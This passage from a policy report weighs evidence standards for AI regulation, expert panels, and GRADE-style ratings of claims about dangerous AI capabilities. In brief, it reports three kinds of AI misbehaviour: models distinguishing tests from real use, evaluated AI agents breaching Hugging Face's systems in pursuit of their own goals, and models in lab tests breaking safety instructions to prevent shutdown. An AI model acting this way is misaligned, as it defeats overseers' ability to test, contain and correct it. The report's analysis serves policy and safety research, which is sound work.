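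Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a problem when the harm has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The example fits their argument a little awkwardly, because the warnings were evidence. But a policy of waiting for demonstrated harm repeats the engineers' mistake of neglecting warnings, since a warning doesn't count as a harm.

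Finally, Casper and colleagues ask who does the research. AI researchers are mostly male and English-speaking, and concentrated in a handful of countries, so they may not think to test for prejudice about caste in India. One study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that their writers cared overwhelmingly about performance. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) reports that only 2% of the papers mentioned any negative potential. But those papers date from 2008 to 2019, and research on AI risks has grown a great deal since then.

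Industry funding is a more serious worry. Hiscott cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of ethics faculty, had at some point taken funding from large technology companies or worked for them. These figures count any past grant or job, so they measure contact with industry, not how much it changed anyone's findings.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people behind a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should have been told. But one of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2025), which Newsom had requested in the month of the veto. The report recommends much of what Casper and colleagues want. An industry tie is a good reason to check someone's argument, but it doesn't reliably predict their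 conclusion.

### Tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the topic removed and ask readers to guess who said them. One is from a doctor testifying to Congress about smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about SB 1047. All three are calls for better evidence before anyone acts, and they are hard to tell apart.

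Li and colleagues give a more detailed history. Robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the link, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for more studies. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous".

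A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, according to Li and colleagues, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

These cases show that companies have held evidence of harm while campaigning for more research, and that doing so can delay regulation for decades. Demands for proof deserve suspicion when they come from people who control the evidence.

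The historical cases do not prove that AI is dangerous, or that people who ask for evidence about AI are stalling. The guessing game is a weak argument because sincere and cynical requests for evidence can use the same words. The cases are also famous because the warnings turned out to be right, and learning how often early warnings are right would require counting the false alarms too. Advocates of waiting choose their cases just as selectively when they cite rockets and steamboats.

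Tobacco is a poor example for acting before harm is demonstrated. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, researchers had already demonstrated the harm by comparing smokers with non-smokers, so a government that sincerely followed the Competitive Enterprise Institute's steps would have had its proof. The tobacco companies' offence was to deny evidence that existed. Climate change is a better parallel, because scientists predicted much of the damage from models before anyone could observe it, and a government that waited to observe it would have acted too late.

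AI companies' motives may also differ from those of tobacco and oil companies. Li and colleagues say they are not suggesting that the motives are the same, and note that many AI companies have called for transparency. Hiscott observes that some AI leaders publicise the risks of their own products, which tobacco executives did not. One cynical explanation is that these leaders want regulators to depend on them for advice. Company influence could therefore exaggerate some risks while hiding others, so a grader can't assume that the truth is worse than the published evidence.

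### Rules that produce evidence

The remedy Casper and colleagues propose depends on the type of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. They draw the opposite conclusion about process regulation, because a government would use it to get the missing information.

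"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for evidence-seeking policy. One is to set up a government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems. Nine would require developers to document something, such as by registering their most advanced models, reporting on risk assessments by their own staff and by independent assessors, monitoring how people use a model after release, and recording how they could shut it down. Under two more, governments would see these documents in full and the public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare one developer's documents with its competitors'. The last three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt reports of serious incidents.

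They argue that documentation has to be compulsory because companies have a reason not to write things down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. Without a legal duty to document, careful companies create evidence against themselves that careless companies avoid creating.

The obvious objection is the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this, and that the worst result of a badly designed registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork. They are probably right about the biggest developers, but they offer no cost estimate, and a fixed legal bill is a greater burden for a small firm. Another fear is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information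 persuaded legislators. That is fair, but a company might still worry about how legislators would interpret an ambiguous incident report.

In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions against the 15 goals:

| Jurisdiction | Fully | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 7 (1 only proposed) |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 |
| Brazil | 3 (all only proposed) | 3 (all only proposed) |
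| United States | 1 | 2 (both only proposed) |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |

The table counts goals and does not measure enforcement. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments or let courts compare documents. Casper and colleagues discussed only federal measures for the United States, and some states have since passed their own laws. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The revenue threshold addresses much of the objection about small firms.

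Illinois has gone further on independent checks. Its SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complains that the three states' transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Audits should help with that, but the piece calls for the stronger step of independent crash tests of the AI products themselves, with the government deciding how much risk is acceptable.

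The EU AI Act covers the most goals, but its incident reporting fits general models poorly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it to general models. The definition covers outcomes such as death, serious harm to health and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model bypassed its safeguards without hurting anyone, the incident might therefore go unreported, even though a regulator would want to know about such a near miss early.

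### Agreeing on the trigger first

Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a solution to the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, but they explain why time alone won't resolve it. AI capabilities improve from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes longer to emerge and major laws usually take years. Early rules can also become outdated. Some governments decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them, but developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model is answering. On the risk of waiting, Li and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, which warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could "make mitigation impossible".

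If-then commitments are meant to settle in advance what evidence would justify action. Transformer gives a formula from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place. For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to ensure that even a determined user could not extract that advice, and protect the model from theft by terrorists. If no model ever reaches that level, the protections never become compulsory. People who disagree about whether such models are coming can still agree on what to do if they arrive.

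Like the spaceflight law, an if-then commitment has a trigger, but the trigger is a test result rather than an accident, so nobody has to be hurt first.

Transformer recommends that governments require companies to write such commitments and keep them, without dictating the contents. SB 1047 would have done this. So far, most commitments are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and what happens when a model crosses one. There is no established mechanism for checking, before a model is released, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

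The bigger problem is that an if-then commitment works only if a test can detect the capability. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss something dangerous. Results can also be unclear. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In effect, the condition had changed from "if the model has this capability" to "if we can't show that it lacks it", which is much easier to meet. A legislature that wrote an if-then commitment into law would have to choose between those wordings, and when test results were unclear, its choice would determine whether any safeguards applied.

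### Where the two sides agree

Both sides think poor evidence is a reason to hesitate over bans and detailed design rules. They also want officials with the expertise to measure harm. Frazier says laws need expiry dates, compulsory reporting and explicit measures of success, and the International Center for Law & Economics wants expiry dates and regular reviews. Casper and colleagues would have little reason to object to these requirements.

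Frazier even praises a Utah scheme that is evidence-seeking in practice. AI companies can negotiate relief from some state laws in return for sharing more information with the state's AI office. One company that uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions has made such a deal, and the state says it will evaluate the system's safety and effectiveness. The scheme's weakness is that it reaches only companies that want something from the state.

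The dispute is therefore over whether a government needs proof of harm before it can compel disclosure. The International Center for Law & Economics lists a California law on documenting training data among the state rules it considers burdensome, and it wants Congress to override state laws on how developers design, train and validate models. This position fits poorly with the precedent the Center itself cites, in which rocket companies had to disclose their safety records from the start.

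The White House's framework similarly directs Congress to override certain state AI laws, and it says little about risks from the most advanced models, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Congress may never pass it. If Congress did override the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois without replacing them, regulators would have to wait for evidence while fewer companies were required to provide it.

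## Leaving the judgement to expert panels

Whether a government waits or acts, it needs someone to judge how strong the evidence is. GRADE users follow rules to make this judgement. The main alternative is to appoint qualified people, let them weigh whatever is relevant, and have them state their confidence in calibrated language, meaning words with fixed definitions. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations founded in 1988 to assess climate science for governments. Two panels now do similar work on AI.

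### Why judgement might beat rules

Judgement is most useful when studies conflict. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites both a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. A GRADE user who couldn't explain the difference would lower the rating for inconsistency. The panel's explanation is that the same technology can have different effects in countries with different institutions. Economists can supply this kind of insight, which a scoring rule can't. But the US figure covers only young workers, so the studies may have measured different groups, and the panel doesn't explain why it prefers its own reading.

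Evidence about AI also comes in forms that no single scale fits well. The panel draws on a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish pupils, benchmark scores, lawsuits, and economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. The panel can work quickly too. In September 2026 it published a brief on a breach that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A systematic review could not have replaced that brief, because there was only one such incident to examine.

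Panels can combine judgement with systematic review. Al Khourdajie (2025) explains in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* that IPCC authors use several methods of synthesis and then agree on a collective level of confidence. But they can no longer cover everything. They cited studies equal to 60% of the indexed climate literature in their first assessment and about 15% in their sixth. Some of that fall may reflect a preference for better studies, but readers need to know how the authors chose what to cite. AI panels have the same problem, since NeurIPS alone received over 25,000 submissions in 2025.

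### The IPCC's two scales

*Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's language, sets out the procedure. IPCC authors first judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far experts agree about it. They then combine the two judgements into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Because agreement counts separately, they can state some confidence in a finding even when the evidence is limited.

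If the authors can also estimate the finding's probability from a statistical analysis or a formal survey of experts, they use the likelihood scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

For example, the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change calls it "virtually certain", meaning a probability of at least 99%, that warming will remain greater over land than over the sea. When the German delegation asked why this wasn't stated as a fact, the authors attributed the remaining doubt to natural variability, which can be high in the near term. Authors are also supposed to leave a "traceable account" so that readers can follow a statement from the summary back to the chapter that supports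 it.

By this standard, when Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", they would be claiming a probability of at least 66%. They may mean that, but readers can't tell.

The scales have drawbacks. According to *Uncertainty*, the IPCC expects a "key finding" to carry a calibrated term, which sidelines work that is hard to calibrate, such as anthropology. Assessments can also omit unlikely disasters. The fourth assessment left out the rapid flow of ice sheets, although it noted the omission, and later guidance urged authors to describe extreme outcomes too. An AI panel would need similar guidance, because nobody can attach a defensible probability to some of the outcomes that worry governments most.

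### Misreading and bargaining

Fixed definitions help only readers who know them. A 2014 study in 24 countries by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that lay readers took the IPCC's likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A reader might therefore take "very likely" to mean about 70%. Printing the numerical range beside the word reduced the error, and a panel on AI safety could do the same with little effort.

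Governments read the terms much more closely. Their delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers sentence by sentence, and *Uncertainty* describes how they did so in the summer of 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate. The delegates compromised by naming the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system". India then suggested that confidence differed among the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair, answered that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed.

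*Uncertainty* interprets the Saudi interventions as partly tactical, because asking for a number or a calibrated term slows the meeting and casts doubt on any statement without one. That seems fair, though the authors kept the substance of the sentence. Approval also helps, because a government that has accepted a sentence will find it harder to dismiss later.

### How the AI panels work

The *International AI Safety Report* has more than 30 writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then goes to advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", so no government or company can block a sentence.

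Bommasani notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the writers accept sources that have not been peer reviewed if they judge them original, influential and transparent enough. This is reasonable in a field where important results often appear first as preprints, but it relies heavily on the writers' care, and the mistaken 77% figure got through every round of review.

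The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. It first met in March 2026 and issued its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its first full report is due in 2027. The panel mentions no outside review in its account of the process, and describes the preliminary report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". It is odd, then, that the official who coordinates the panel's secretariat called the realities described in the report "independently verified" in a press release (United Nations, 2026).

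Neither panel appears to use calibrated language in the IPCC's sense. Bengio and colleagues express uncertainty in ordinary prose, with sentences such as "Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI assistance remains uncertain".

The UN panel defines no scale in the main text of its report. It does usefully list seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the effects of AI on jobs and whether rules on AI work. Elsewhere it relies on ordinary words, writing for example that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Here "may" could mean a chance of 1% or 60%.

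The panel's later brief on the Hugging Face breach is more careful in one respect. According to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty about this as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. However, the press release also includes the sweeping claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", without a stated level of confidence.

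### Summarising evidence and forming a consensus

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* argues that many people produce evidence on AI and a few bodies synthesise it, but no body helps scientists reach a consensus, meaning general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence built up over time. Bommasani, who wrote the paper, thinks this gap is more basic than the lack of a scale. Bommasani considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best synthesis available, but it already takes more than a hundred people many months, and its writers identify existing agreement without trying to create more. The international AI summits are too political to build consensus.

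Bommasani therefore proposes that NeurIPS start with pilot projects. To be legitimate, a consensus process needs expert participants and must be easy for other scientists to join. It must also be credible to outsiders. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and already runs an online system for reviewing papers in public. It could follow the IPCC in using repeated discussion instead of voting, and calibrated language for questions on which people still disagree.

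One objection is that AI companies are heavily involved in NeurIPS as attendees, leaders and funders. Bommasani accepts this and thinks the conference could manage it much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That may be optimistic, because a conference can't replace its funders as easily as it can reassign a paper to another reviewer. Expertise is also a problem, because machine-learning researchers are well placed to agree on what a model can do, but much less so on whether chatbots harm children or how a labour market will adjust.

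Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN panel existed, and added a footnote that its function was still unclear. The panel has since described its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. This fills part of the gap, but 40 people recording what scientists think is very different from thousands of scientists working out what they agree on.

### Who picks the panel, and who pays for it

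Readers who rely on a panel's judgement have to trust its members, so most criticism of the UN panel is about independence. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so.

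Governments objected anyway. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. It also reports that the Trump administration complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, although two members are listed under the United States. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

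The most detailed criticism comes from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but doesn't disclose the amounts, any conditions or the members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They also note that the panel warns about companies testing their own products, then relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. Bengio and colleagues do the same, but at least mark such sources with an asterisk.

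The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. The panel states that it had full discretion over what went into the report, so governments apparently did not edit it line by line. But governments keep some leverage, because the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews its wider agreement on digital policy.

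Disclosure is the easiest problem to fix. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They want the UN panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a standing committee to review them, with rules for when members must step aside. Their case grew stronger in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but the panel should disclose them itself.

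The critics disclose connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, some of the same researchers argue that the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical failure of the AI model (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). The criticism is partly unfair, since the panel's "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But the panel called the agents' goals the graver concern, and experts in corporate liability might have ranked the security lapses higher.

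The AI panels also share members. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the UN panel. The UN panel also cites the report. A legislator should therefore give their agreement less weight than agreement between two independent panels.

Cutting a panel off from governments altogether would create a different problem, because governments might ignore a panel they had no part in creating. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that scientists need freedom from political influence but governments need assessments that take political realities into account.

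### What an outsider can check

A legislator might doubt the statement by Bengio and colleagues that, on early evidence, reliance on AI tools "can weaken critical thinking skills". The legislator can look up the studies they cite and see who wrote and reviewed the report. But the summary doesn't show how many studies the writers considered, which they rejected, or why they wrote "early evidence suggests" instead of something firmer. A GRADE table would give the number of studies, the estimated effect, the rating, and the reason for each downgrade. If the legislator thought that an experiment on students barely applied to office workers, the table would show whether the graders had allowed for that.

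For a question like loss of control, the panel's approach works better than GRADE. A GRADE table would list very little evidence and almost certainly end in a rating of "very low". The UN panel explains that the danger requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and argues that the breach involved all three. An outsider can dispute each part of that explanation, which is more useful than disputing a rating.

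Panels are weakest at reporting a study's findings accurately. The UN panel writes in its executive summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the body of the report that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary omits the country, changes the year, replaces "roughly" with "over", and gives no reference that would lead a reader to the original. Somebody writing a traceable account would probably have caught these changes, because they would have had to compare the two sentences.

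An AI panel could provide such accounts for just the few findings that legislators are most likely to quote. For each one, it could publish a defined level of confidence, the reasons for that level, any dissent, and the passage and studies behind it. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel for much of this, including calibrated language. The IPCC didn't settle on one approach for all three of its working groups until 2010, but an AI panel could start from the IPCC's guidance.

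## Grading claims about dangerous AI capabilities

A panel that wanted to publish its confidence in a finding could use GRADE's steps to determine it. Those steps are hard to apply to severe risks, because the worst outcomes haven't happened and nobody would run an experiment to cause them. The tables below give this report's illustrative grades for three claims that recur in AI policy: that AI helps novices do dangerous biology, that the length of task AI can complete doubles every few months, and that AI systems which disobey instructions in laboratory tests may also disobey in use. No GRADE panel has checked these grades, and a careful grader could put any of them a level higher or lower.

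### Novices in the laboratory

The best public evidence on the biology claim comes from an uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had to work out, without instruction, how to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless.

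The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with the models cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

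The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. Of its members, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the AI group was an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned result. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

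The claim graded here is that current AI models raise a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus.

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | High | The evidence is a randomized trial |
| Risk of bias | None | Assessors did not know who had used AI, and the researchers registered the main outcome in advance |
| Inconsistency | None | No other trial of this size exists to disagree with it |
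| Indirectness | Down 2 | The tasks were harmless and left out parts of a real project; the models date from mid-2025 |
| Imprecision | Down 2 | Only nine people succeeded, and the interval runs from a large fall to more than a doubling |
| Publication bias | None | Nobody outside the AI companies can count their unpublished tests |
| **Grade** | **Very low** | |

Some of the mismatches behind the rating for indirectness suggest that the trial overstates the danger, and others suggest that it understates it. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder than the trial. The models also ran without the safety filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so participants may have had more help than a member of the public would get. On the other hand, newer models are probably more helpful, and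 people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. GRADE takes off levels for a mismatch whether the true effect is likely to be larger or smaller than the measured one, so a minister can't tell from the rating whether the danger is likely to be greater or less than the trial suggests.

The trial is imprecise because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasts are also a reason to be cautious about leaving such questions to expert judgement, since the experts expected AI to more than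 double the success rate and the trial's main outcome showed no sign of that.

The trial's finding of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that AI doesn't help, though a legislator could easily read it that way. The trial gives much better support to a narrower claim, that mid-2025 models probably did not triple novices' success at these tasks. The interval's upper end of 2.62 excludes a tripling, and the evidence would not be marked down for indirectness, because the trial tested the same tasks and models that the claim covers. It would be marked down one step for the small number of successes, which would make the rating moderate.

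Whether that is reassuring depends on how much help would be dangerous, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this. If the harm were a pandemic, even a 40% increase might be too much.

Other uplift studies do little to improve the grade. According to Hong and colleagues, most public studies tested people on written plans or on finding information. The few run in a real laboratory, including one that Anthropic published in 2025, were short or had ten or fewer participants.

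A more recent pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes from outside biology. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same piece of AI training software run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot did not test work with viruses, but it measured how much difference a newer model makes, which graders otherwise have to guess when they assess indirectness.

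### How fast the tasks are getting longer

The claim about task length rests mostly on METR's measurements. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. Its staff then give the tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long people took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

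METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon doubled about every seven months. It recalculated the trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the trend again for METR in November.

| Source | Date | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, first estimate | March 2025 | About 7 months |
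| METR, models since 2019 | January 2026 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| METR, models since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, models since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| United Nations | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 | About 3.6 months |

The UN panel's citation looks correct. Its range of four to seven months matches METR's January figures for models since 2023 and since 2019. Less than five months later, METR's newest figure was 3.6 months, below that range. Even a small difference in doubling time compounds. Over the two years that a law might take to pass, the tasks would become about 11 times longer at a doubling time of seven months, 64 times longer at four months and 100 times longer at 3.6. The panel could also have mentioned the figure for models since 2024, which was already below its range when the panel published.

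Bengio and colleagues measure capability by task length instead of a rate. In February 2026 they wrote that AI agents could "reliably complete" some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that in the same month METR put the time horizon of one new model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Both figures could be right, although they differ by a factor of 24. METR's 12 hours is the task length at which the model fails half the time, while "reliably" implies a higher success rate, and the horizon is always shorter at a higher success rate. A reader who didn't know this would think that two respectable sources disagreed.

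Even a figure for a single model can go out of date. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A policy document could have cited the old GPT-5 figure accurately and been wrong a few months later, even though the model hadn't changed.

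News reports add errors of their own. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of seven.

GRADE has no settled starting point for evidence about a trend, so METR's tests start at high in the next table, as a good survey would. The table grades two versions of the claim. The narrow version is that the horizon of leading models on METR's tasks has doubled every three to seven months. The broad version is that the length of work AI can do in real jobs has doubled at the same pace.

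| Step | Narrow | Broad | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | High | High | METR measured the models directly |
| Risk of bias | Down 1 | Down 1 | METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest |
| Inconsistency | None | None | Estimates vary with the period, but all are a matter of months |
| Indirectness | None | Down 1 | The tasks are self-contained, easy to score and mostly in software |
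| Imprecision | None | None | The interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days |
| Publication bias | None | None | METR's policy is to publish every estimate for a public model that it can stand behind |
| **Grade** | **Moderate** | **Low** | |

The doubling time is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

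The uncertainty is greater still for the newest models. The interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues have since used new, harder tasks and report horizons of up to 27 hours. Such tasks are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

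A noisy measurement can also mislead a good forecaster. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but after the Opus 4.6 result, she decided in March that this was much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January prediction, although it comes from different tasks.

People tend to hear the broad version of the claim. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because the tasks METR tests are much tidier than real work and need no knowledge of a particular workplace.

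Internal company figures support METR's caution. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That success rate is nearly METR's 50% mark, but the tasks are roughly a tenth as long as 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate, and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's.

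Those comparisons cast more doubt on the level than on the direction, so the table takes off only one step for indirectness. OpenAI's figure was 23% in March, so its agents were improving quickly on real work too, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and may not extend to other work.

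An AI system that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as able. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal units, as a thermometer does for temperature. If that is right, no one can grade the claim that AI ability is growing exponentially, but they can still grade the narrower claim that the time horizon on METR's tasks is growing exponentially.

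Neither grade applies to claims about the future. The UN panel adds that if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The arithmetic is sound, but the measurements don't show how likely the trend is to continue.

### Disobedience in tests and in use

The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions in order to prevent a shutdown. In a typical test, researchers give a model a goal, an instruction that conflicts with the goal, and a way to bypass the instruction. They then count how often the model bypasses it.

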